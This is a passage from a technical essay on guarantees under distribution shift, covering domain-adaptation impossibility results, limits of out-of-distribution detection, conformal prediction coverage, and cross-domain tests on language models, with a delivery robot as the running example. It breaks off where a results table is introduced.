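Domain adaptation means using labeled data from one distribution to make predictions on another. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give the learner something the robot's developers lack before launch, which is unlabeled inputs from deployment, as many as it likes. They study three assumptions:

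- **Covariate shift:** the right answer for any given input stays the same, and only the mix of inputs changes.
- **Similar inputs:** the two input distributions are close under a weak distance, which compares only the probabilities of regions where two candidate predictors disagree.
- **A shared predictor:** some predictor in the class under consideration has a low error on both distributions.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared predictor are together enough. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift cannot replace either one. If either is missing, even under covariate shift, then for every learning algorithm and sample size there is a case in which, with probability at least one half, the deployment error is at least 50%.

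Evenly spaced points on a line illustrate the case without a shared predictor. The odd-numbered points are in calibration and the even-numbered points are in deployment. Every calibration point has the answer 0, while the deployment points all have the answer 1 in one world and 0 in the other. No point occurs in both distributions, so the covariate shift assumption holds in both worlds. If the candidate predictors are thresholds, any two of them disagree on an interval, and the numbers of odd and even points in an interval differ by at most one. With 1,000 points of each kind, the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any interval therefore differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so its deployment error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%.

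The total variation distance in this example is 1, the largest possible. The weak distance has the practical advantage that one can estimate it from unlabeled samples, but here it is close to zero.

Photographs are much like these points, since a camera almost never takes exactly the same picture twice. Ben-David and colleagues point out that we can infer little about new pictures from an assumption about what happens when an identical input recurs.

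Their theorems are about learning a predictor, whereas the robot's developers already have one and want to bound its error. The construction also applies to the developers' problem. Whatever the component answers on the deployment points, the calibration data and the unlabeled inputs are consistent with a world in which every correct answer is the opposite. The only safe bound on its error is therefore 100%.

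The difficulty persists in settings far less extreme than that one. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* assumes that the weak distance is zero, that some predictor in the class makes no errors in deployment, and that every region is at least half as likely in calibration as in deployment. Even then, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. The paper obtains a similar result when the labeling rule changes only gradually between nearby inputs. Most of the required samples can be unlabeled, and in the settings where the paper gives a working method, the labeled sample can stay at its ordinary size.

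### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers who can't bound the shift might try to identify each unfamiliar image as it arrives, so that the robot can stop. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A detector typically reduces the image to a score and raises an alarm if the score falls in some range.

Suppose a detector flags 5% of calibration images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that it also flags 5% of images from some other distribution, so it does no better than chance at telling the two apart. This holds even if the score uses perfect knowledge of $P$. The theorem assumes that different images can share a score, which is hard to avoid when one number stands for a whole photograph. The undetectable distribution gives each score the same probability as $P$ does, but divides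 that probability differently among the images that share the score.

The undetectable distribution in the theorem need not contain anything new. If the score is the image's true probability density under $P$, a wholly new image scores zero and the detector catches it. But the detector misses a changed mix of familiar images, such as a move to evening deliveries, if the scores stay in the same proportions. In practice, the density is an estimate. Generative models trained on pictures of animals and vehicles have assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to their own training images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to estimation error and show that even a small error can be enough to cause it.

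The result also applies only to judging one image at a time, as a robot at a curb must. An operator who pools a week of images can compare whole distributions instead.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a detector trained only on familiar data can approach the best achievable error as the data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and new distributions under consideration. It cannot if all pairs are allowed, because some pairs overlap. Even without overlap, it cannot if the class of detectors has limited complexity, any input can be flagged by some detector in the class, and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept. For sufficiently large standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.

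Digital images technically meet this condition. There are $256^{150{,}528}$ possible color images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels per color, a number with more than 362,000 digits. Meeting the condition offers little reassurance, because learnability means only that enough data would eventually suffice.

The positive results are more useful when new inputs differ clearly from familiar ones. Fang and colleagues show that if a gap separates the two, then under suitable conditions detection is learnable and a nearest-neighbor method works. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) extends the theory to the field's common evaluation metrics and again finds both impossible and learnable cases.

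Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result and find more conditions under which detection is possible. They allow any detector and let the amount of data needed vary from case to case. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and new inputs is not enough to guarantee that detection is possible, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection becomes possible if a gap of known size $\tau$ separates them, or if one of the two distributions has a density that varies smoothly enough. With a gap, their general procedure amounts to accepting an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of some calibration example.

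For the robot, this requires every new kind of scene to lie more than $\tau$ from every familiar one, but a hole that looks like a shadow may lie within $\tau$ of one. The developers have replaced the claim that deployment inputs stay close to calibration inputs with the claim that anything new will be far from them, which the calibration images can't establish either.

### Coverage for each input

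If conformal intervals had 80% coverage for every image, changing the mix of images could not bring coverage below 80%, as long as the right answers stayed the same. The developers would not need a radius for such changes.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier proofs that a method guaranteeing coverage at each individual input, for all distributions, must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, unless particular inputs recur with positive probability. This is because the method has almost certainly never seen the exact input before, and without an assumption of smoothness the right answer there could be anything. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that, at 80% coverage, any given answer, such as 6 km of clear sidewalk, must therefore be in the robot's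 interval at least 80% of the time, whatever the image shows.

Barber and colleagues then try a weaker goal, coverage within every group that makes up at least a share $g$ of cases. A trivial way to achieve it is to use intervals that miss at most $\alpha g$ of all cases, since they then can't miss more than a share $\alpha$ of any such group. Barber and colleagues prove that, when inputs are continuous, no method can do essentially better. To get 80% coverage in every group that makes up a tenth of scenes, the developers need 98% coverage overall. That takes at least 49 calibration scores, and with exactly 49 the largest error sets the width of the interval. For groups of 1%, they need 99.8% coverage and at least 499 scores.

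This result applies to shift because coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of scenes is equivalent to coverage under every change in the mix of scenes that makes no scene more than ten times as likely. So even developers who know this tenfold limit, and know that the right answer for each scene won't change, have to accept very wide intervals if they assume nothing else.

Naming the groups in advance, for example day, dusk and rain, loosens the limit. Each group can then be calibrated separately, with reasonably narrow intervals possible. The number of groups this can handle depends on their VC dimension, which measures how many ways the groups can divide a set of points. If the groups are all the balls in an embedding space with 384 coordinates, the VC dimension is 385. Barber and colleagues' theorem for exchangeable data shows that no method then beats the trivial one with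 191 or fewer calibration images. Their positive result requires a VC dimension far below $gn/\log^2 n$, which is only about 520 for groups of 10%, even with a million images.

More recent work relaxes the goal further. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) surveys several such attempts and notes that even relaxed targets have proved difficult to meet.

### What the worst case leaves open

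Each of these proofs relies on a worst-case world for a given method, and none shows that such a world is likely. Snow, for instance, is probably one of the easier changes to detect, and nobody expects December's right answers to be the reverse of whatever the component outputs. Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation works in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, or because the cases that arise are closer to average than to worst. None of these theorems is therefore evidence that a particular robot will fail.

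The two-worlds argument does not undermine all statistical inference, even though all inference rests on some assumption. The confidence interval for summer images, for example, assumes random sampling. The developers can make that assumption true by choosing their test images at random from a large pool, but they have no way to choose December's scenes at random.

The argument also applies only to calibration data. Weather records might show that snow covers the sidewalks on at most 20% of delivery days, which would be a good reason to bound the share of snow scenes. But that bound covers only one kind of change, which somebody thought to look up.

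### Extra information and its gaps

The two-worlds argument as first stated doesn't cover unlabeled deployment images, because they depend on $Q$. If a program can tell old images from new ones with accuracy $a$ on an even mix of the two, the total variation distance is at least $2a-1$. A simple program could spot the warmer camera colors 84% of the time, so the distance is at least 0.68. But the radius has to be an upper limit on the distance, and this is only a lower limit. A program that does no better than guessing doesn't show that the distance is small, because it may be using the wrong features, as happens when intervals are used to separate odd points from even ones.

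The images also arrive too late to support a claim made before launch, and images from October don't show what December's will look like. Most importantly, they come without correct answers. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that without these answers one can't estimate the total variation distance in a standard coverage bound.

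*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) gives an exact condition for estimating a classifier's deployment accuracy when nothing is assumed about the classifier. The calibration distribution, the deployment inputs and the assumptions about the shift must together uniquely determine the right answers. Knowing only that the shift is one of two standard types is not enough.

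For example, suppose an image either has a dark patch ahead or doesn't, and the component answers "not clear" whenever there is one. Dark patches appear in 20% of calibration scenes and 60% of deployment scenes. Under covariate shift, half of the dark patches are still obstacles. Under label shift, obstacles become more common but clear paths look the same, so one in nine still has a dark patch.

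| Scenes per 100 | Calibration | Deployment, covariate shift | Deployment, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark patch, blocked | 10 | 30 | 55 |
| Dark patch, clear | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| No dark patch, clear | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Component's error rate | 10% | 30% | 5% |

The unlabeled images are the same in both deployment columns, yet the error rate triples in one and halves in the other.

If the developers assume covariate shift, that assumption settles which column applies, and they can reuse the calibration answers, giving more weight to scenes that have become more common. But this works only for scenes in the calibration data. If that data has no snow images, no weighting can produce an answer for snow, a limit that *From Approximation to Emergence* calls support mismatch. Lin and colleagues add that estimating the weights for raw prompts is infeasible, and that even with embeddings, a large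 shift can make the weights so uneven that the prediction set includes every answer.

The assumption itself can fail in an open-ended setting. A dark shine on the pavement is water in July but may be ice in December, so photographs of a safe path and an unsafe one could be identical.

The remaining option is to assume a known family of shifts. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for detection, because a test can be optimal against a correctly specified alternative. Safety engineers do something similar when they define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that safety claims hold only inside this domain. In their example, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European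 sign is inside it, even though the car's model may never have learned that sign from the few training images that show it. For a fully autonomous vehicle, the domain is the whole real world, so it excludes nothing.

A family of shifts can also come from the differences between environments where the component has already worked, as long as the next change resembles the earlier ones.

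## Estimating a radius from earlier shifts

The two-worlds argument applies to developers who have only images drawn from $P$. A company that has already moved its robots into nineteen districts also has evidence from those moves. It can measure how far each move took the inputs from the calibration distribution and use the largest distance as the radius for the next move. This is the best-supported argument for a particular radius, and a simpler version works within a single city.

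### Variation within the calibration data

Images from one city already vary, with some showing dusk or rain, and the component probably does worse on some images than on others. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) use this variation to choose a radius for conformal prediction. They reason that future data may well differ from the whole calibration set as much as parts of that set differ from each other. So they seek coverage within every kind of scene, which also holds for any new mixture of those scenes.

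The developers don't have to name the kinds. The method picks a random direction in the space of inputs and sorts the calibration cases along it. It then finds the unbroken stretch with the worst coverage among those that hold at least a set share of the data, such as a third. It repeats this for many directions (5,000 in one experiment) and sets the threshold high enough that the worst stretch meets the target in, say, 95% of them. A faster version fits a regression to find the direction in which the nonconformity scores rise most steeply, and checks only that one.

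The threshold then implies a radius. Suppose a margin of 1.0 m covers 80% of the robot's distance errors overall, but the darkest third of the images needs 1.6 m, which covers 90% of all calibration images. The method uses 1.6 m. Cauchois and colleagues measure shift with f-divergences, which depend on how much more or less likely each outcome becomes. For one of them, the chi-squared divergence, a threshold that covers a share $\beta$ of calibration cases still covers at least

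$$\beta-\sqrt{\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}$$

after a shift of size $\rho$. Setting this to 0.8 with $\beta=0.9$ gives $\rho\approx0.11$.

The extra margin also helps against shifts that nobody looked for, as long as they move the scores no further than the margin allows. If 10% of winter scenes are snow, all with errors above 1.6 m, and nothing else changes, coverage falls from 90% to 81% and still meets the target. With 15% snow, it falls to 76.5% and misses the target. The margin came from dark images taken in summer, so whether it is large enough for snow is a matter of luck.

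To test a real shift, Cauchois and colleagues used new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that other researchers had built by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Even with this small change, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell to 88% on the new CIFAR-10 images, against a target of 95%, and to 80% on the new ImageNet images, against a target of 90%. The robust method had higher coverage with every way of choosing directions that they tried, and its prediction sets were not much larger.

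They also tested nine small regression datasets, reweighting the test cases to change the mix of inputs. Here they fixed the radius at roughly the median size of these shifts, which a developer would not know in advance. Average coverage then exceeded the target on five datasets where the ordinary method had failed.

Cauchois and colleagues call their method for choosing a radius "still heuristic". Their results are good evidence that the method helps when someone collects the same kind of data again, but moving a robot to another climate is a much bigger change.

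### Measuring a real shift

The two Lévy–Prokhorov parameters are easy to set when the shift is known. Aolaritei and colleagues created the shift in their ImageNet tests, so they set one parameter, the share of changed inputs, from the fraction of labels they replaced, and the other, the movement of the scores, from the noise they added. Their method kept its 90% coverage, while ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the shift grew. The prediction sets were about as large as those from Cauchois and colleagues' chi-squared method, whose radius had to be tuned by trial and error.

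Nobody knows these numbers in advance for a camera in a new forest. iWildCam is a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, sorted in 182 classes. Its shifted test set comes from new camera positions, so the light, vegetation, viewing angle and mix of animals differ. Aolaritei and colleagues calibrated a network on photographs from familiar positions, then computed its coverage on the shifted set for a grid of score movements from 0 to 2 and changed shares from 0 to 2%.

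Ordinary conformal prediction, with both parameters at zero, fell short of 90% coverage. Parameter pairs that just reached 90% gave prediction sets of about 7 of the 182 classes. Because the score is the negative logarithm of a probability, a movement of 2 admits labels to which the network assigns as little as about one-seventh of the probability that the ordinary threshold requires.

A list of seven candidates could save a biologist a lot of sorting. But finding the parameter pairs that reach 90% required the correct labels for the shifted photographs, and anyone who has those labels can calibrate on them directly. Aolaritei and colleagues leave automatic estimation of the two parameters to future work. Their map is still useful as a measurement of one real shift, and an operator with many sites could collect such a measurement at each.

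### Ranking the next site among earlier ones

Suppose the delivery company has measured the distance from the calibration distribution to each of its 19 districts. If the next district is exchangeable with these, each of the twenty is equally likely to have the largest distance. The next one therefore exceeds all the earlier ones with probability at most 1 in 20. For $m$ earlier sites,

$$\Pr\big[D_{m+1}>\max(D_1,\dots,D_m)\big]\ \le\ \frac{1}{m+1}.$$

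This is the argument behind conformal prediction, applied to districts instead of images. If the company uses the largest distance so far as its radius, it needs 19 sites for 95% confidence, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. The argument works for any distance measure, and the only condition on how the distances vary is that they are exchangeable.

The number of sites also limits how low a failure rate the company can promise. If the largest Hellinger distance so far is 0.1, the error bound is 5.7% for a component with 1% calibration error. The next district has up to a 5% chance of lying outside the ball, where the theorem allows an error rate of up to 100%. Averaged over both possibilities, the limit is 0.95 × 5.7% + 5%, or about 10.4%. With 999 sites it would be 5.8%. More images from the same 19 districts can't bring the limit below 5%.

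Measuring the distances between images is hard too, and distances between scores require right answers from every district. But a company that has right answers from 19 districts can rank their error rates without estimating a radius. If the worst district had an error rate of 4%, the next district's error rate exceeds 4% with probability at most 5%. A radius becomes useful when the company replaces the component, because the distances between input distributions still apply, while the error rates were measured on the old component.

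Exchangeability is the weakest assumption, since companies don't usually choose their sites at random. A sensible operator starts with wide, quiet sidewalks, so the twentieth neighborhood is likely to be harder than the first nineteen. Surveying nineteen neighborhoods in one summer also provides evidence about a twentieth in the same city in summer, but not about another city or about December.

A company can make the assumption true by design. It could list the 200 districts it hopes to serve, draw 19 at random and survey each for a full year. Each of the other 181 then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the largest measured distance, so on average at most about nine would. Using that distance as the radius is as defensible as relying on a well-run opinion poll, provided the list of districts stays fixed and the period of use resembles the survey year.

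### New uses of a general-purpose model

The provider of a general-purpose model with thousands of customers could treat each customer's use as a site, which would give it far more sites than most robot operators could ever reach. It could check a sample of answers from 999 customers and publish the worst error rate it found. If the next customer is exchangeable with those 999, the chance of a higher error rate is at most one in a thousand.

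But new uses differ from old ones in systematic ways. People often try something because a new model has just made it possible, or because nobody had thought of it before. Past uses drawn at random from a log are therefore not a random sample of future uses.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is also an average over customers, and a customer may know that its case is unusual. If most of the 999 uses involve summarizing documents, the robot's operator has no reason to think that "Has the light turned green?" falls at a random place in the ranking. Comparing only with other robots that cross streets makes exchangeability more believable, but it may leave only a dozen sites. With fewer than 19 sites, the radius for 95% confidence is infinite.

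Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, ran into this limit when testing investment portfolios with 12 calibration periods.

Guo refines the ranking argument for cases with more calibration tasks. One model predicts the new distribution, and this prediction is the center of a Wasserstein ball. A second model predicts the distance from the center to the true distribution. On separate calibration tasks, Guo ranks the amounts by which the true distance exceeded the predicted one, then adds the amount at the required rank to the predicted distance for the new task. The sum is the radius, so hard tasks can have a larger radius than easy ones. The 95% guarantee still follows from exchangeability between tasks.

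Guo tested this on simulated tasks under varying conditions, with 1,000 test tasks in each of four groups. One version predicted the ball's center from the conditions, and the other used an empirical center regardless of the conditions. The table shows how often the ball contained the true distribution, according to a numerical approximation of Wasserstein distance. The target was 95%.

| Test tasks | Center predicted from conditions | Empirical center |
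|---|---|---|
| Conditions within the training range | 94.7% | 95.3% |
| Conditions below that range | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Conditions above that range | 76.2% | 95.5% |
| Deliberately wrong predictive model | 19.4% | 68.9% |

The learned center and radius worked for conditions between familiar ones but failed for conditions beyond them, where a developer most needs a radius. The cruder center did better in unfamiliar conditions but also fell well short in the last group.

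Averages can also hide failures. In a separate experiment with 25,000 newsvendor problems like Scarf's, the calibrated radius was large enough in 95.5% of cases overall, but the rate ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% depending on the combination of demand pattern and sample size.

Guo notes that the distances needed to train such a model are unavailable in an ordinary application with a single environment. The developer needs simulated tasks with known distributions, repeated environments, or an observable proxy for the distance, with error that can be controlled.

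### Tying the shift to something observable

Sometimes the cause of a shift is visible while the system runs. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, determines how the environment behaves. Their planner steers a simulated vehicle among other moving agents and adjusts its safety regions based on that quantity.

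In Rahaman and colleagues' experiment, the vehicle briefly watches the other agents and measures how fast they drift sideways. It passes this speed to a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into samples. The researchers had trained the model on errors in predicting the agents' paths under several traffic patterns, so it can generate synthetic errors that match the observed traffic. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a region around each agent's predicted path, and the planner keeps the vehicle out of these regions.

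The synthetic errors won't match the real ones exactly, so the planner enlarges each region by a margin based on a radius $r$. This radius can be much smaller than the radius needed around a fixed calibration set, because the generator has moved the center of the ball toward the new conditions and $r$ only has to cover the generator's inaccuracy.

The tests used ORCA, a simulator of agents that avoid each other, to model a two-lane corridor with two other agents. Rahaman and colleagues created ten traffic patterns that moved steadily away from the original one, and trained the diffusion model on every second pattern. The target was 90% coverage.

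When the vehicle planned its whole path at the start, regions calibrated on one fixed pattern led to frequent safety violations. Regions calibrated on synthetic data without the margin still led to some. With the margin, safety was nearly perfect and coverage met the target in all ten patterns, including the five the generator had not seen. When the vehicle replanned at every step, it collided less often even with methods whose coverage had dropped, so frequent replanning accounts for some of the safety.

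The safety theorem assumes that the distance between the real and synthetic error distributions is at most $r$, and that the planner can always find a permitted path. Rahaman and colleagues write that without prior knowledge "it is not possible to know the distribution shift". They estimate $r$ from data recorded under the same conditions or, for new conditions, from the most similar conditions already seen. Four of the five unseen patterns lay between two trained patterns and the fifth was one step past the end of the range, so these results, like Guo's best ones, are mostly evidence about interpolation.

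The delivery robot could measure light level or snow depth in the same way. This might work well for an ordinary winter, if the company had data from both lighter and heavier snow. It would help less at a crossing like the one in Tallinn, because two crossings can have the same light level when only one has an illuminated advertisement behind the signal. People may also step aside for the robot or block it, and Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the vehicle's own behavior to future work.

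### Finding the radius that breaks a requirement

A developer who can't defend a radius can still work backward from a requirement. They choose the highest error rate $C$ they would accept and find the radius at which the bound reaches it. For the Hellinger bound, with calibration error $\varepsilon$, this break-even radius is

$$\rho^*=\sqrt{1-\cos\!\big(\arcsin\sqrt{C}-\arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)}\,.$$

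The table gives it for two components. The table also gives the share of all inputs that would have to be wholly new to break the requirement, if the component failed on every new input and nothing else changed.

| Highest acceptable error | Radius, 1% component | Radius, 0.1% component | New inputs, 1% component | New inputs, 0.1% component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.030 | 0.078 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
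| 5% | 0.089 | 0.137 | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0.156 | 0.204 | 9.1% | 9.9% |

At a limit of 5%, cutting the calibration error tenfold raises the break-even radius by about half but raises the tolerable share of new inputs only from 4.0% to 4.9%. Most of the gain protects against familiar difficult scenes appearing more often.

Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou proposed in 2023, uses a target in place of a radius when choosing a model or a decision. As Li and colleagues explain, the user sets a target loss $t$, and any loss above it may grow only in proportion to the distance from the calibration distribution:

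$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ t+\kappa\,D(Q,P)\quad\text{for every } Q .$$

A solution's fragility is the smallest $\kappa$ that works for it, and the method looks for the solution with the lowest fragility. A looser target generally allows lower fragility.

In the three-scene example from the start, suppose the component fails on all snow and on 1% of everything else. With a target of 5%, its fragility is 0.395 per unit of Wasserstein distance. The winter mixture is 0.30 away, so the error there is at most 5% + 0.395 × 0.30, or 16.9%, and the actual error is 15.9%. The inequality holds at every distance, so nobody had to choose a radius. But the calculation needed a complete list of scenes and the component's error rate on each, which nobody has for open-ended inputs.

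Li and colleagues find that a radius is better when the user knows the size of a shift but not its direction. A target can be better when the user knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. Winter resembles the second case, because the company knows it will be darker and snowier but not by how much. They say that without any information about the shift, the user has no principled way to set either the radius or the target.

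Other versions of the idea start from a finished analysis. The stability value of Gupta and Rothenhäusler is based on the smallest shift that would overturn a statistical conclusion, such as the sign of an effect. They measure the shift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, another f-divergence, and convert it to a number between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean a tiny shift is enough. For the robot, raising the error rate from 1% to 5% takes a divergence of 0.041, so the stability value is $e^{-0.041}\approx0.96$. An analyst can also let one variable shift at a time, such as the time of day, to see which overturns the conclusion most easily.

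Mike Li, Namkoong and Xia look instead for the worst subpopulation of a given size. If 1% of the robot's answers are wrong, a group made up of a fifth of the scenes could contain all the errors, which would give it a 5% error rate. The 5% requirement therefore holds for every group that makes up at least 20% of calibration scenes, but may fail for smaller ones. If the developers consider only groups defined by recorded attributes, such as hour and weather, smaller groups may pass too.

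Stability values and worst subpopulations come only from reweighting cases already in the calibration distribution. If that distribution contains no snow, any distribution with snow has infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, and no calibration subgroup includes snow, so neither method measures tolerance for it.

A break-even number is useful for comparing two components if both use the same distance and calibration distribution. It can also show where more data would help. For example, if a small shift toward dusk violates the requirement, the developers should photograph more scenes at dusk.

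The break-even radius is more informative when compared with measured shifts. If six of the company's 19 districts lie beyond it, the bound can't show that the component meets the requirement in districts like those. The component may still meet it there, because the bound allows for the worst shift of each size, but the company would need test results from those districts to show that it does. If all 19 lie inside the radius and the next district is exchangeable with them, the ranking argument applies again. The chance that 19 districts fall inside the radius and the twentieth falls outside is at most 5%.

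Without such measurements, a decision-maker can't turn a break-even radius into a probability that the requirement will hold. The radius depends only on the component, the calibration data and the requirement, so it is the same whether a robot stays in one summer city or moves to a snowy one. The winter mixture is at a Hellinger distance of 0.32, which is larger than every radius in the table.

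## Controlled tests of guarantees under shift

A developer can compare a break-even radius only with shifts that somebody has measured. Some researchers measure the effect of a shift directly by calibrating a guarantee on one labeled dataset and counting how often it holds on another. These shifts are larger than those in the C-RAG tests, which only reweighted examples from the same dataset. In most of the tests on language models, coverage fell below the target for at least some pairs of datasets. One of the largest drops came when the questions stayed the same and only the settings for running the model changed.

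### From one exam subject to another

Lin and colleagues used about 10,000 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection, covering 17 subjects and with six options each. They calibrated ordinary conformal prediction on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of different subjects, with a target of 90% coverage. They did this for 16 open models from nine families, including Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and Qwen. The nonconformity score was one minus the probability the model gave to an answer, so a prediction set contained every answer whose probability was above some cutoff.

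With the ordinary method, every model had some pairs with coverage well below the 90% target. For several models, more than half of the pairs missed the target.

Their repair gives more influence to calibration questions that resemble the new subject. It needs a batch of questions from that subject, without the answers, and works as follows:

1. A small pretrained network turns every question, old or new, into an embedding with 384 coordinates.
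2. A classifier learns to tell the two subjects' embeddings apart.
3. Each calibration question gets a weight, which is the classifier's odds that the question came from the new subject, adjusted for the number of questions on each side.
4. The method adds an imaginary question with an infinite score and gives it the largest weight found in step 3.
5. The cutoff is the lowest score at which the questions up to and including it hold 90% of the total weight. Every question in the new batch gets the same cutoff.

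The same steps apply to the robot's ten calibration images. At an 80% target, the ordinary method took the ninth smallest distance error, 1.2 m. Suppose the two images with the largest errors, 1.2 and 2.0 m, were taken at dusk and get a weight of 2 each, while the other eight get 1 each. With the imaginary image, the total weight is 8 + 4 + 2 = 14, and 80% of that is 11.2. The images with errors up to 1.2 m have a total weight of only 10, so the cutoff moves to 2.0 m. If the dusk images had a weight of 5 each, all ten images together would have 18 of the total weight of 23, or 78%. That is below the 80% target, so the interval would have to contain every distance.

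How soon this happens depends on how uneven the weights are. The effective number of calibration questions is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Lin and colleagues prove limits which imply that, at a 90% target, the prediction set has to contain every option when this number is below 9, and never has to when it is 81 or more.

An earlier weighted method gave each new question its own weight in step 4, so a large shift could force every answer into the prediction set. To avoid this, Lin and colleagues give up the earlier method's exact guarantee, which held if the weights were right and only the mix of questions changed.

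Reweighting raised median coverage for all 16 models, and far fewer pairs fell well below 90%, while the prediction sets grew modestly. Three embedding models and three kinds of classifier gave similar results. The gains were largest where the ordinary method had done worst, and pairs that already met the target changed little. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method responds to the shift rather than just enlarging every set. That is plausible, but the experiments don't compare reweighting with a stricter cutoff for every pair, which would probably also help most where coverage was lowest, because those pairs have the most missing answers to recover.

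The theorem for the reweighted method is

$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 0.9-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_i\,\mathrm{TV}_i\big].$$

Here $\pi_i$ is calibration question $i$'s share of the total weight. $\mathrm{TV}_i$ measures how much the distribution of the list of all scores, including the new question's, changes when the new score and score $i$ are swapped. It is the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the swap, given the weights. If the questions are exchangeable and have equal weights, the swap leaves the distribution unchanged and the sum is zero. Otherwise, estimating the sum requires the correct answers to the new questions.

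Lin and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, the sum is small if the scores change smoothly across embeddings, meaning that questions with similar embeddings are about equally hard for the model. Checking this also requires correct answers. Lin and colleagues could measure coverage because they had the answers for all 17 subjects, but a developer who used the method on a new domain without correct answers would not know the cutoff's coverage.

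*C-GRPO* (2026) compares measured coverage with a simpler limit of this kind. It calibrates a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tests it on other domains. Coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is weak evidence that the guarantee is useful there, because the minimum falls as the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions grows, and GSM8K questions are easy to tell apart from GPQA-Diamond questions.

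### Declining uncertain questions

In *SConU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They asked Llama 3.1 8B each question fifty times and scored each answer by how rarely it came up. They calibrated the prediction sets on psychology questions to miss the right answer at most 28% of the time, but on mathematics questions the sets missed it 83% of the time.

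The 28% limit came from the model's abilities. For about 27% of questions in the hardest subject, none of the fifty responses was right, and no cutoff can add an answer that the model never produced. For the larger Qwen2.5 32B, the share of questions with no right response was 1.5% in psychology and 16.4% in chemistry. A developer who calibrated that model on psychology could therefore promise a 5% error rate that no cutoff could deliver on chemistry. The larger model also failed the transfer test. When calibrated on biology with a limit of 20%, it missed the right answer on 56% of chemistry questions.

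Many of the failed prediction sets were empty, probably because the model usually repeats the same answer to a psychology question, so the calibrated cutoff requires an answer to come up often. Its answers to a mathematics question vary more, and none may come up often enough to meet the cutoff. An operator can at least see an empty set and treat it as an abstention.

Wang and colleagues add a formal test for when the system should abstain. For each new question, they measure how much the model's answers vary, then calculate the share of calibration questions whose answers vary at least as much. If that share is too small, the system declines to answer. With calibration on psychology questions and testing on mathematics questions, this cut the rate of missed answers from 83% to 15%.

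They don't report how many mathematics questions remained after the test, but the two rates imply a limit. Before the test, 17% of the prediction sets contained the right answer. If the test didn't change those sets, and 85% of the remaining ones contained the right answer, then at most 17/85, or 20%, of the questions remained, so the system must have declined at least 80%. Kotte's formula for the minimum abstention rate gives the same figure.

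Declining is sensible for a small model that can't do most of the mathematics, but a delivery robot that declined four scenes in five would mostly be driven by its remote operator. The test can also decline up to 28% of questions even without a shift, because Wang and colleagues set its significance level equal to the error limit. And because it responds only to uncertainty, it passes questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly.

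A better score can reduce both errors and set size. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, repeated the cross-subject test on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their score combined the answer's frequency with how much the question reduced the model's uncertainty about its answer, measured at each layer. The average rate of missed answers was 11.9%, compared with 14.4% for a stricter version of SConU, and the average set shrank from 2.17 to 1.80 answers. These averages cover many pairs of subjects, so they could hide a pair as bad as psychology and mathematics. The paper claims no formal guarantee under shift.

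### The same questions with different settings

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and the trained models fixed and varied numerical precision and temperature, two settings that operators often change after calibration. Operators can lower precision to save memory, storing a model's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Temperature is a number that divides the model's raw scores before a formula turns them into probabilities. Combining three precisions with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2 gave 12 configurations.

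The experiments covered eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning questions), DBpedia-14 (sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes) and MobileActions (choosing functions on a phone). In the main test, the deployed model always ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, while calibration used each of the 12 configurations in turn. The target was 90%, and the table gives averages over the eight models.

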